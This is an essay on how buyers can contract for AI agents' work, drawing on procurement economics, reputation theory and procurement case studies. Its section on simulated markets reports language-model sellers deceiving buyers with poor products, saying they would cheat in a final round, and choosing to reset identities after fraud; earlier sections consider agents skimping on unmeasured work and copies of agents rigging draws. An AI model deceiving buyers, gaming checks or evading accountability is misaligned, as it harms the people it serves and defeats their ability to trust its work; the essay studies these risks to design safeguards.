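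The best floor p is the one at which the buyer gains as much from a supplier whose cost is exactly p as from a random supplier with a lower cost. In this example, the buyer's net gain from a supplier with cost c, after correcting for paying cheaper suppliers more, is 2c − 2c². The average net gain over all costs below p is p − 2p²/3, which equals the gain at p when p = 3/4. If the floor were lower, the buyer would still gain by adding slightly more expensive suppliers to the draw. Raising it above 3/4 would add suppliers who bring the average down.

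The best floor for the buyer is lower than the best floor for society. In the example, total surplus is 2/3 in the ordinary auction and rises with the floor to 5/6, when the winner is chosen completely at random. The buyer stops at a floor of 3/4 because raising it further would mostly increase what the buyer pays.

A floor also changes the effect of extra bidders. In the ordinary auction, adding the cheap and unreliable agent D made the buyer worse off. Lopomo and colleagues show that extra bidders generally have this effect, because the lowest cost among many bidders tends to be very low. With the best floor, however, more bidders drawn from the same population improve the result, and the buyer can keep the same floor however many there are.

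The link between cost and quality only has to hold on average. In an extension of the model, suppliers with the same cost can differ in quality, and v is the average quality of suppliers at each cost. Lopomo and colleagues prove that the buyer then loses nothing by ignoring what suppliers say about their quality. This fits the earlier example in which all three agents claimed a success rate of 100%.

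Low bids can also be linked to poor work among suppliers of equal ability. In another extension, the winner chooses how much effort to make and pays a fine that grows as its effort falls. Suppliers differ only in how much they save by cutting corners. A supplier that saves nothing makes full effort at a total cost of 1, while one that saves the most makes half the effort at a total cost of 3/4, including the fine. The second supplier can underbid the first because it will do worse work.

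Zhang generalizes the floor by having the buyer accept bids only within certain intervals. An agent whose cost falls in a gap has to bid the lowest permitted amount above that gap. The gaps cover the parts of the cost range where quality rises too fast for price competition to be useful. All agents in the same gap bid the same amount, so the buyer draws lots among them. Zhang proves that, under mild conditions, no other rule gives the buyer a higher expected gain.

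His example is a machine that earns the buyer a steady income until it breaks down. Each of two sellers has a cost equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a machine that costs q is worth 1/(1.33 − q). The value rises from 0.75 to only about 1 over the first third of the cost range, then to about 3 at the top. Under the best rule, sellers may bid anything from 0 to 0.346, or exactly 1. Sellers with low costs compete on price. If both costs are above 0.346, both sellers bid 1 and draw lots. The buyer gains 0.448 on average, compared with 0.413 in an ordinary auction and 0.394 from choosing a seller at random.

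The gap gives sellers a new reason to bid low, so the rule needs an extra provision. Suppose both sellers have a cost of 0.6. Each bids 1, wins half the time and earns 0.2 on average. If one of them bid 0.346 instead, it would certainly win, and under the usual second-price rule it would receive the rival's bid of 1 and earn 0.4. Zhang's rule therefore pays a winner in the lower interval only 0.673 when its rival has bid 1. The seller would then earn only 0.073 by undercutting, so it bids 1.

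### Asking bidders to explain low prices

Public buyers more often respond to very low bids by questioning them. Article 69 of the EU's 2014 directive on public contracts requires an authority to ask for an explanation when a bid looks abnormally low for the work. The bidder may point to an economical production method, an unusual technical solution, especially favourable conditions for getting supplies, or the originality of its proposal. The authority may reject the bid only if the evidence does not satisfactorily account for the low price, and must reject it if the price is low because the bidder is breaking environmental, social or labour law. Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, notes that apart from such breaches the rules do not expressly oblige the authority to reject an abnormally low bid.

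This procedure deals with a different problem from the one in Manelli and Vincent's model. If an authority questioned agent A about its bid of 20, A could truthfully answer that its costs are low because it uses a small model and makes a single attempt. The authority would have no grounds to reject the bid, and A would win and fail seven times in ten. Questioning is better suited to bids below cost, such as those of the insolvent builders that Calveras and colleagues describe. It also protects a bidder that bids low because it is efficient, whereas a floor puts efficient and careless bidders into the same draw.

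According to Lopomo and colleagues, some authorities reject low bids by formula, throwing out either bids far below an engineer's estimate of the cost or the highest and lowest bids. The second method encourages bidders to settle on a high price. If they all bid the same amount, anyone who goes lower is rejected as extreme, so nobody has a reason to undercut. A price floor avoids this problem because it never disqualifies a supplier for being cheap. Some Japanese procurement auctions already have price floors, as do certain auctions for American Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people.

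A buyer of AI work could also ask bidders on large contracts to explain a low price. It could check part of the explanation by comparing the bid with the published price of the tokens the job is likely to need. But an agent could write a convincing explanation whether or not it was true.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Many tasks have some results that the buyer can measure and others that it cannot. A buyer can test whether a program gives the right output more easily than whether another developer will be able to maintain it next year. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that paying only for the measured results can be worse than paying a fixed amount, because it can draw effort away from the unmeasured ones.

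Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills to drill pupils for the tests, and preferred a fixed salary. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides its attention among several tasks, and the burden on the agent depends only on the total. Extra pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others.

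Suppose a buyer gives an agent 10 units of computing time to write a program. The agent can spend them on passing the tests or on making the code easy to maintain. For each, the first 5 units are worth 10 apiece to the buyer and any further units are worth 2 apiece. On a flat fee, the agent gains nothing by favouring either part, so it may as well follow an instruction to divide its time equally, which makes the work worth 100.

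Suppose the buyer adds a bonus for progress on the tests. However small the bonus, the agent earns most by spending all 10 units on the tests, and the work is worth 50 + 10 = 60. A larger bonus makes the agent work harder but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent can buy up to 5 more units of computing time at 3 each, and the bonus is 4 for every unit spent on the tests. The agent buys all 5 and spends 15 units on the tests. The program is then worth 70, the extra computing costs 15, and the buyer owes 60 in bonuses on top of the flat fee.

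The buyer could try to measure maintainability too, for instance by asking a reviewer to score the code, and pay the same rate for both parts. The agent would then have no reason to neglect either of them, but its pay would depend partly on the reviewer's whims. Holmstrom and Milgrom write the joint gain of buyer and agent as

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where t is the agent's effort on each task, B its value to the buyer, C its cost to the agent, r the agent's dislike of risk, α the rate of pay for each measure, and Σ the variance of the measurement errors. The last term is the cost of making the agent bear risk.

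If r is 0.1 and the errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for the tests and 100 for the reviewer's score, the risk premium is 0.05 at a pay rate of 1 for the tests alone. It is 5.05 at a rate of 1 for both measures, and about 1.26 at half that rate. The buyer therefore has reason to lower the rate for the tests, even though it can measure them almost perfectly, because that rate has to stay in line with the rate for the noisy score. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder it is to measure the activities that compete for an agent's attention, the weaker the incentives for any one activity should be. A fixed wage can be best even when good measures of some of the work exist and the agent responds strongly to incentives.

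Porter and colleagues' rule is at the other extreme, because it makes the full value of the task depend on the acceptance test. That is the right amount to tie to the test if it covers everything the buyer cares about. If the test covers only half, the agent has a strong reason to put its effort into that half.

A flat fee does not make an agent work, however. In the calculation above, the buyer supplied the computing time, so the agent could not save money by using less of it. An agent that pays for its own computing would cut back on both parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers can use restrictions instead of incentives. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands during working hours because the commission rewards attention to the job, while an office worker on a fixed salary needs stricter rules. They also cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ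 their own sales staff rather than independent agents when sales performance is hard to measure. A buyer of AI work could do something similar by renting a model and running the agent itself with a set budget, so that no outside company profits from doing less.

Another suggestion is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A buyer could auction the job of writing code that passes a set of tests, with pay tied strongly to results, and hire a separate agent at a fixed price to review how clearly the code is written. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A badly designed program may pass every test and still need rewriting after the review.

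### What the buyer gives up

A buyer who makes a fixed offer loses the information about costs that competing bids provide, and a small error in the price can be expensive. If the buyer in the three-agent example offers 39 instead of 40, C declines, the work is worth 45 on average, and the gain falls from 20 to 6. If it offers 50, everyone accepts, but the gain falls to 10.

The buyer can also be wrong about the link between cost and quality. Suppose all three agents succeed 90% of the time despite their different costs. The auction then hires A for 30 and the buyer gains 60, compared with 50 from the random offer of 40. The buyer loses 10 by making the random offer here, and 20 by holding the auction in the original example. A buyer unsure which case it faces should make the random offer only if it thinks the chance that quality rises with cost, as in the original example, is more than one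 in three.

The specialised agents that Yang and colleagues expect would strengthen the case for the auction. Suppose an agent that costs 15 and succeeds 90% of the time joins the original three. It wins the auction and receives 20, and the buyer gains 70. Under the random offer, it gets the job one time in four, and the buyer gains 27.5. The buyer would prefer the random offer only if it were more than two-thirds sure that no such agent is in the market.

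Floors and gaps use more of the information in the bids, but to set them the buyer needs to know more about how costs are distributed and how the value of the work changes with cost. The two worked examples lead to opposite conclusions. In Zhang's example, a floor at any level does no better than an ordinary auction, because the worry there is about the expensive sellers. If the buyer of the machine used the floor of 3/4 that was best in the example of Lopomo and colleagues, its gain would drop from 0.413 to about 0.36, less than it would get from a completely random choice.

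When Lopomo and colleagues applied their design to Italian public procurement, they had estimates of bidders' costs and records of the winners' delays and cost overruns, but no measure of how strongly low costs went with poor performance. So they varied the assumed strength of that link from 0 to 1. At 0, an ordinary auction was best. At about 0.5, the best price floor increased the buyer's gain by about 2.5%, and at 1 by 15%. They present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not as policy advice. Field studies of procurement give some evidence on the strength of the link, but for building work, not AI agents.

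A platform that handles many similar tasks could estimate the link by giving some of them to randomly chosen agents and comparing the results. A record of auction winners alone would not be enough, because it leaves out the more expensive agents that lost. The platform would also need some way to judge the results, even one too rough or too late to base payment on. If nobody can evaluate the work, as with some security reviews, the buyer would have to guess at the link.

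Random choice has another weakness among AI agents, because copying an agent costs almost nothing. If A's owner enters ten copies of A under different names, the draw has twelve entrants, the work is worth 37.5 on average, and a buyer paying 40 loses 2.5 on average. Entering copies in an auction would not give the owner this advantage, because only the lowest bid wins. A marketplace could limit each owner to one entry in the draw, but it would have to know who owns each agent.

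The models of Zhang and of Lopomo and colleagues leave out collusion and the entry of new suppliers. They also assume that suppliers look alike to the buyer before they bid. When Lopomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in numerical examples, the buyer still did best to limit price competition among cheap suppliers, but it chose the one it had less reason to worry about instead of drawing lots. Neither model includes repeated dealings, in which a buyer can refuse to rehire an agent that did poor work.

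## The case for relying on reputation

Supporters of reputation argue that an agent paid a fixed fee still has something to lose by doing a job badly if it expects more work, because the buyer, and others who hear how it performed, can choose not to hire it in future.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of losing future business is enough to stop a firm from cheating. They assume that no court enforces contracts and that firms care only about money. The first assumption is most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger, their example. The idea is much older. They quote Adam Smith's 1776 observation that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

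### The margin that keeps an agent honest

Suppose an agent does a series of similar jobs. It earns a margin m on each, which is the price minus the cost of doing the job properly. It can save s by doing one job badly, but buyers then notice and never hire it again. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of income from the next job. It is below 1 because the money comes later and the next job may never come.

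An agent that cheats gains s and gives up δm + δ²m + δ³m and so on, which adds up to δm/(1 − δ). It therefore does best to stay honest if

δm/(1 − δ) ≥ s, or equivalently m ≥ s(1 − δ)/δ.

If cutting quality saves the agent 10 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the margin must be at least 1.11 per job. This is enough because an agent that cut quality would lose the margin on every later job, and those lost margins are worth 10 today. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (working paper 1980, published 1983) derives the same rule. The price of a good product must exceed its cost by r times the saving from cutting quality, where r is the interest rate between one sale and the next, or 1/9 when δ is 0.9.

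A reputation deters cheating only when the agent would save less by cheating than its reputation is worth. At a margin of 1.11, the agent's reputation is worth 10 to it, so it would still cheat on an unusual job where it could save 50. A clean record on small jobs therefore gives little protection on a large one.

Reputation suits a buyer that needs the same kind of work every day much better than one that needs it once a year. If the jobs came a tenth as often, the discount factor from one to the next would fall to about 0.35, and the margin would have to be 18.68, nearly twice what the agent saves by cheating.

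### Bad work that buyers notice late, or never

Shapiro extends the rule to buyers who find out about bad work only after n jobs. The agent can then cheat n times before it loses any business, so the margin it needs rises to s(1/δⁿ − 1). In the example, the margin rises from 1.11 to 2.35 if buyers take two jobs to notice, to 3.72 if they take three, and to 18.68 again if they take ten.

When buyers discover only some of the bad work, the required margin is 1.11 divided by the share they discover. It is 2.22 if they discover half and 11.11 if they discover a tenth. For a pure credence good, such as a security review that finds no weaknesses, buyers never discover bad work, so no margin is high enough.

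Honest agents also fail sometimes, which Shapiro's rule does not cover. Agent C succeeds 90% of the time if it checks its work and 30% of the time if it saves 20 by skipping the checks. Suppose the buyer pays a fixed fee and drops C after its first failure. C may then lose its future income even if it checks its work, so that income is worth less to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, C needs a margin of about 7 over its cost of 40 to make checking worthwhile. At a fee of 47, the buyer gains 43 per job on average, compared with 30 under Porter and colleagues' rule. But the buyer must already have found C, and will lose it after ten jobs on average. If the buyer drops C only half the time it fails, the margin has to rise to 10.7.

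### What competition does to the margin

In the textbook competitive market, the price falls to the cost of production. An honest firm then earns nothing on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that at this price firms always cheat. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality they can check before buying, so nobody supplies anything better. A higher price gives the firm a reason to keep its promises, which can leave both sides better off.

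This makes it hard to combine reputation with a price auction. If several companies offered copies of C, a second-price auction would push the fee down to 40, or to 20 if at least two of them planned to skip the checks. At 40, the winner has no profit margin to protect, and at 20 it would lose money by doing the job properly. A buyer that relies on reputation has to pay more than the least its agents would accept. A price floor does this, though Lopomo and colleagues proposed theirs to keep unreliable suppliers from winning, not to reward reliable ones for staying reliable.

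Such a margin attracts other firms. Klein and Leffler expect them to compete it away by spending on things that are worth nothing if customers leave, such as advertising a brand name. That spending works much like a deposit, since a firm that cheats loses it.

Their result also requires that a cheating firm cannot expand its sales too much before customers find out. With an interest rate of 5%, they allow an increase of up to 20 times the normal output, and they call the requirement quite reasonable. It's less reasonable for software. Zhang and colleagues point out that an owner can replicate an AI agent to work on many jobs at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing.

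In the example with a saving of 10, an honest agent's present and future jobs are together worth 10 times its margin. An agent that takes on five jobs at once and does them all badly earns five times its margin plus 50, so the margin has to be at least 10 to keep it honest. If the agent can take on ten jobs at once, no margin is enough. A marketplace could prevent this by limiting how fast an agent's workload may grow.

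### What newcomers pay

In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to sell its first product at the price of the lowest quality, however good the product is. If new firms could charge more, anyone could enter, sell low-quality goods once at a profit and leave. For example, if the buyer paid every new agent 47, assuming it was as good as C, A would earn 27 per job until its first failure, and the buyer would lose an average of 17 per job.

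An honest newcomer therefore starts with a loss. If good work costs 10 more than bad work, it loses 10 on the first job and then earns 1.11 on each later one. Those later margins are worth 10 when it enters, so it breaks even over its lifetime. If buyers take three jobs to recognise quality, it loses 27.10 before it earns anything. On this view, the high price that established firms charge is a return on their early losses.

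The loss a newcomer takes while building a reputation is like a deposit, in that it excludes honest agents that can't afford it. Zhang and colleagues expect buyers' uncertainty about new AI agents to slow adoption, lower what buyers will pay and give the agents fewer chances to learn from real jobs. They suggest that an agent may sensibly accept badly paid work early on for the experience. A company with many agents can afford this more easily than an independent developer, so a market that relies on reputation may favour firms that are already large.

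### A utility that rated its contractors

Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied how ACEA, a large Italian utility company, added reputation to its auctions. ACEA hires local contractors for part of its work and used to give each contract to the lowest bidder. In 2007 it tried ranking bidders on a weighted sum of their price discount and a reputation index, the contractor's average performance over the past year. According to a summary by Bocconi University, the contractors maintained the power grid and the index counted for 25% of the score.

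If both parts of the score run from 0 to 100, a contractor with an index of 90 has a 16.25-point advantage over one with an index of 25, who would have to offer a discount almost 22 points larger to catch up. A good record therefore allowed a contractor to win at a higher price, which is the margin that Klein and Leffler's argument requires.

The contractors complied with 25% of the safety and quality parameters that ACEA audited before the change, and with 90% afterwards. Andreyanov and colleagues report that every supplier improved on every parameter, that the improvement lasted and cost ACEA virtually nothing, and that ACEA's own service got better. Prices could have risen because better work costs more, or because well-rated contractors could charge more. The second effect disappears if every contractor improves, since equal ratings give no bidder an advantage and they compete on price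 again.

This is strong evidence that contractors respond to the prospect of future contracts, though it comes from one company. ACEA also hired contractors repeatedly and could audit them in detail, advantages that many buyers of AI work lack. An earlier version of the study, *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, counted 136 parameters and found larger improvements on those with more weight. Contractors put more effort into whatever counted for more, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, so a rating of this kind needs to cover most of what the buyer cares about.

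### When everyone has five stars

Most online marketplaces get their ratings from customers instead of auditors. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers had become substantially more positive over time in five marketplaces. On the online labour market it studied most closely, the share of workers with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years, so buyers there learn little from a perfect rating.

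The workers may have improved, and some of the increase in ratings does reflect more satisfied customers. But in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of their paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to customers applying lower standards. They explain that customers have something to lose by giving a bad rating, and that future customers judge a rating against what others receive. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating harms a worker, so mildly dissatisfied customers also give five, and the standard drops further.

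The marketplace introduced a new feedback system that was private at first, and customers were candid. When the feedback suddenly became public, scores began to rise.

Inflated ratings have the same effect as forgiving buyers. If customers report only half of C's failures, C needs a margin of 10.7 instead of 7 to keep checking its work. ACEA avoided the problem because its own auditors scored the contractors, and ACEA gained from accurate scores. Automated tests of an agent's work would also avoid inflation caused by politeness, but an AI agent that writes reviews for its owner might inflate them if sellers can retaliate against a bad review.

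### Simulated markets with language-model agents

Two simulations from 2026 tested whether reputation disciplines sellers when language models are both the buyers and the sellers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard credence-goods experiment in which four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A treatment that costs the expert 6 solves either problem, and one that costs 2 solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every role.

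An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Erlei and Meub compared a market with no rules to two alternatives. Under "verifiability", customers can see which treatment they received, so experts cannot charge for the other one. Under "liability", experts must solve the problem.

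Liability worked best in single-round markets, with every customer taking part. Experts could still cheat by overcharging or by giving the expensive treatment for a small problem. Those not instructed to consider the customer did overcharge, but this only moved money from customers to experts. Without rules, customers avoided all experts except those instructed to maximize the joint income of both sides, who priced so low that they lost money.

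Reputation needs repeated dealings, so Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, customers could recognise each expert from one round to the next but could not share what they knew with one another. The table gives the average combined income of a market over the 16 rounds. This income would have been 102 if all the customers had stayed out, and 384 if every customer had received the right treatment.

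| Experts' instructions | Rules | Experts not recognisable | Experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated objective | None | 234 | 322 |
| Maximize own income | None | 244 | 155 |
| No stated objective | Verifiability | 129 | 242 |
| Maximize own income | Verifiability | 158 | 201 |

Reputation increased income in three of the four cases and cut it sharply in the fourth, but it barely made the experts more honest. In markets without rules, experts with no stated objective gave the cheap treatment for nearly all big problems when customers could not recognise individual experts, and for 87% when they could. Experts told to maximise their own income gave the cheap treatment for every big problem, whether or not customers could recognise them. In the human experiment that Erlei and Meub used for comparison, the share of big problems given the cheap treatment fell from 73% to 64% when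 customers could recognise experts.

The customers were a large part of the problem. A customer knew when its problem had not been solved, because it received nothing and still had to pay. It could then have refused to go back to that expert, but customers mostly looked at prices and returned once prices were low enough. With self-interested experts whom they could recognise, they earned 55 in total, compared with the 102 they would have received by staying out. Klein and Leffler's condition assumes that buyers punish cheating, which these customers did not do.

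One reason to expect little from reputation in this experiment is that everyone knew round 16 was the last. An expert had nothing to lose by cheating in that round. Customers who foresee this have no reason to reward good behaviour in round 15, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. Buyers might do better if they also shared their experiences with each other and their dealings had no known end.

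Changing the experts' instructions made more difference than any reputation did, but a buyer in a real market does not write the seller's instructions. Experts told to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer gave the cheap treatment for a big problem less than 5% of the time.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates online selling instead of expert services. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer, while a poor one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. A seller that passes off a poor product as a good one therefore earns a profit of 6 instead of 4. Buyers discover the quality after the purchase and leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that everyone can see.

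In one version of the market, sellers could also stake 8 on their claim about a product's quality. A buyer could pay a fee of 1 to challenge the claim, and received the stake if the claim was false. This is a deposit like those discussed earlier, except that the seller chooses whether to offer it. Staking on a false claim earns a seller less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of such claims.

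With ratings alone, sellers passed off poor products as good ones in about 46 of 357 sales, averaged over five runs. With both ratings and stakes, they did so in 14 of 462. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. But when the experimenters told sellers that rivals were cutting prices, cheating was about as common with stakes as without them.

These results are stronger evidence for stakes than against ratings. The platform fixed the prices, and buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so a bad rating did not reduce a seller's sales or income. Lei and colleagues calculate that a profit-maximizing seller would have cheated on every sale, and the GPT-4o sellers cheated far less than that. The stakes worked only because buyers could verify quality after buying.

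The experimenters also asked the sellers what they would do if the current round were the last, and every seller answered that it would sell poor products. Human sellers behave similarly, though less uniformly. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that the negative feedback sellers received rose by 44% before they left.

### New names

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating cannot return under a new name. A person who loses a professional licence would find it hard to do this, but an AI agent's owner may only have to register another account. Lei and colleagues asked their sellers to imagine that fraud had ruined their ratings and that they could reset their identity. The sellers chose to reset it in 63% of answers.

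If newcomers receive the same fee as established agents, an agent can cheat on every job and change its name each time. Two remedies are the low starting price in Shapiro's model and an entry fee. With a saving of 10 from cheating and a discount factor of 0.9, an entry fee of 11.11 is enough to deter this, because paying it again before the next job costs the agent 10 in present value. An honest agent pays the fee once and recovers it through a margin of 1.11 per job. Under either remedy honest newcomers bear the cost, since buyers cannot distinguish them from returning cheats.

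A marketplace could avoid that cost by verifying who owns each agent and attaching the record to the owner. This check would make the lasting reputations that some marketplaces now promise much more valuable. It would also make records harder to fake. Without it, an owner can have its agents hire one another and exchange good ratings. This costs little more than the marketplace's fees, because the payments stay with the owner.

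### New models under an old name

An agent's track record can also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues define reputation as buyers' belief about an agent's ability, given its history, and they let that ability change over time. A human contractor's ability usually changes slowly, but an AI agent's can change overnight when its owner replaces the underlying model.

Suppose agent C has succeeded in 90 of 100 jobs, and its owner switches to a model that costs 20 less per job and succeeds 30% of the time. After 20 more jobs, the record still shows a success rate of 80%, and the owner has saved 400. A longer record falls more slowly, so if C had succeeded in 900 of 1,000 jobs, the owner could use the worse model for 200 jobs before the rate fell to 80%. This can happen without the owner intending it, since a new model that is better in general can be worse at a particular kind of work.

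ACEA's index covered only the past year, which limits the problem. A buyer could go further and count only the last ten jobs. The worse model would then almost certainly show three or more failures, but the original C would do so about 7% of the time by bad luck.

The marketplace could instead start a new record with each model version, but every update would then make the agent a newcomer again. If a version lasts only ten jobs, the agent needs a margin of 1.81 rather than 1.11 to recover a loss of 10 on the first job. It also has no reason to do the tenth job well unless poor work hurts its owner's reputation too.

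Copies of an AI agent share the same abilities, so one buyer's experience with one copy is informative about all of them. An agent that works for a hundred buyers at once can therefore build in a day a record that would take a freelancer months. How much buyers can learn from that record still depends on how well they can judge the work.

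## What public procurement shows about price competition and quality

Governments have often changed how they award contracts, and they keep records of each job's expected cost and completion date. Economists use these records to check whether contractors perform worse when price counts for more. The records rarely cover the quality of the finished work, so most studies rely on cost overruns and delays instead.

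### Turin's move to the lowest bid

Between 2000 and 2006, Italian law required public authorities to award most works contracts below about €5 million by average-bid auction, in which the winner is a firm that bids close to the average. Italy had tried awarding contracts to the lowest bidder, but unreliable contractors kept winning with very low bids. Italy first demanded larger deposits from such firms, then changed the award rule.

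Firms in these auctions offer a discount on a maximum price. The authority leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts and averages the rest. It then averages the discounts above that figure, still leaving out the highest tenth. The largest discount below this second average wins. Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 40%. Without the 10% and 40% discounts, the average is 17%. The discounts of 18, 20 and 24% average 20.7%, so the firm that offered 20% wins, and the authority disqualifies the two firms that offered more.

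A firm's own costs matter little here, because it wins by guessing where the other bids will cluster. Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, compares the outcome to an unfair lottery. The riskiest firms are no more likely to win than others, but groups of firms can rig the result. If the owner of the firm that offered 16% enters ten more bids of 11%, the two averages fall to 13.2% and 16.7%, and the 16% offer wins. The owner of an AI agent could do the same by entering bids from copies of the agent, as they could in a random draw.

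About 95 firms were accused of forming eight cartels to rig average-bid auctions around Turin. After the case became public, the city began awarding all its contracts to the lowest bidder in January 2003, and the county of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other authorities from copying it until 2006. Decarolis could therefore compare how results changed in Turin and at similar authorities in northern Italy that kept average-bid auctions. The contracts were simple, mostly for roadworks, and worth between €300,000 and €5 million.

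| Change after the switch to the lowest bid | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount (% of maximum price) | up 12 to 14 points | up 8 to 9 points |
| Cost overrun (% of maximum price) | up 4 to 7 points | up 0 to 2 points |
| Delay (% of agreed time) | up 19 to 39 points | up 8 to 13 points |
| Time from opening bids to award | up 24 to 34 days | up 35 to 59 days |

The county's increases in overruns and delays were too small to distinguish from noise in the data. In the city, extra payments after the award used up between a third and half of the initial savings. The final cost was still lower in both authorities, by about 8% of the maximum price.

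Decarolis links the county's better results to its more thorough checks on low bids. Engineers can ask a bidder to justify its price, and the lowest bid failed this check in about one auction in ten. He estimates that the engineers' extra time cost no more than €19,000 per contract, compared with savings of €80,000 to €100,000. But two authorities are too few to establish that the checks caused the better results. The county also had a smaller budget and less freedom to raise money, which gave it other reasons to resist extra payments.

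The evidence on performance is weaker than the evidence on price. When Decarolis allowed each authority's results to follow its own trend, the increase in the city's discounts halved to about 6 points but remained clear. The increases in overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant. Part of the fall in prices may also reflect the end of the cartels.

Later reforms showed how much work lowest-bid awards create for the buyer. From late 2008 to May 2011, Italy banned average-bid auctions for contracts above €1 million. Among authorities that had avoided lowest-bid awards until then, the average discount rose from 16% to 36%, and the average time from opening bids to award rose from 30 days to 113. Small authorities complained that they lacked the staff to check bids properly, and the government allowed average-bid auctions again. These figures do not measure how well the contractors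 performed.

Average-bid awards, however, often pass over the most efficient firm. Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing public procurement auctions*, used Italian data to estimate the efficiency lost by using average-bid awards instead of lowest-bid awards that include a check on the winner. His lower-bound estimates range from 11% to 41%. The price floor that Lopomo and colleagues proposed is less wasteful in principle, since bidders above the floor still compete on price.

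Two older American studies, which Decarolis reviews in his work on Turin, also found worse performance under stronger competition. Cameron studied 93 long-term contracts utilities used to buy power in the 1980s and found that auctions raised the probability of breach by 50% compared with negotiation. Ashenfelter and colleagues studied 378 construction contracts in New York, where a policy replaced general contractors with competition among many smaller ones, and found that overruns and delays got worse.

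### More bidders and different winners

American defence contracts allow a cleaner test of competition itself than Turin, which changed the rule for choosing a winner. In the American contracts, the lowest technically acceptable quote always wins, and only the number of firms that hear about the contract changes. With some exceptions, officials must advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to exceed $25,000, and they may choose whether to advertise smaller ones. The share they advertise jumps from about 30% just below the threshold to about 50% just above it.

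Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, used this jump to study about 86,000 fixed-price contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. The average contract received 3.5 bids. Advertising added about 2.3 bids and lowered the price by 6%. Among firms with several contracts, advertising also raised the share of contracts with cost overruns by 7.6 percentage points and the share with delays by 5 points.

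Carril and colleagues then compared contracts won by the same firm. The effect on overruns fell to 2.2 points and the effect on delays to −1.3, neither distinguishable from zero. A given firm therefore performed about as well when it faced more rivals. Overruns increased because advertising brought in different firms. This is the adverse selection that Manelli and Vincent modelled. In a fuller model of the market, differences between local firms and the outsiders that advertising attracts account for 77% of the increase in overruns.

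According to this model, outsiders have slightly lower production costs than local firms and, for more than 80% of contracts, pay almost nothing to prepare a bid. They are also more prone to overruns. Among outsiders, firms with lower costs tend to have higher overruns on service contracts, but the link is not very strong. A cost advantage of 30 percentage points goes with overruns about 7 points higher, so on these figures the cheaper outsider is usually the better bargain. But overruns measure only part of what a buyer loses from poor work.

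The result also depends on what the buyer is purchasing. Carril and colleagues ranked products and services by the average overrun on contracts below $20,000. By this measure, fuel, lumber and medical supplies are simple, while medical services and housekeeping are complex. Advertising lowers prices by about 4% in the simplest quarter of purchases and 9.6% in the most complex quarter, but overruns and delays clearly increase only in the most complex quarter. In the model, advertising lowers the final cost of simple purchases, including overruns, and raises it for complex ones.

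On average, the present rule still saves the Defense Department about 0.94% compared with no advertising. Carril and colleagues estimate that advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would cut costs by 1.5%, or $104 million a year. Leaving the decision to officials would work less well for the most complex purchases, because officials give too little weight to overruns relative to the award price.

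The design gives stronger evidence than the Turin study because it compares thousands of similar contracts on either side of an arbitrary threshold. Its results may not apply to larger contracts. It also uses past overruns to rank how complex purchases are, so it is less surprising that overruns rise most among those ranked as complex.

Carril and colleagues report that Coviello and Mariniello, who studied a similar advertising threshold in Italy, found more bids and lower prices but no effect on delays. Most of those contracts were awarded by average-bid auction, which rejects very low bids and so should limit the damage that extra bidders can do. Advertising also added only 3.3 bidders to an average of 36.

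### When private owners negotiate

Public officials often have to award contracts by auction, while private owners can choose how to award theirs and bear the cost of choosing badly. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 and found that owners negotiated almost half of the non-residential projects rather than putting them out to bid.

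Their analysis suggests that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available. Auctions may also stifle communication, which keeps the owner from drawing on the contractor's expertise during design. Builders who notice a mistake in the plans have little reason to point it out before the award, because they can bid low and charge for the correction once the owner depends on them.

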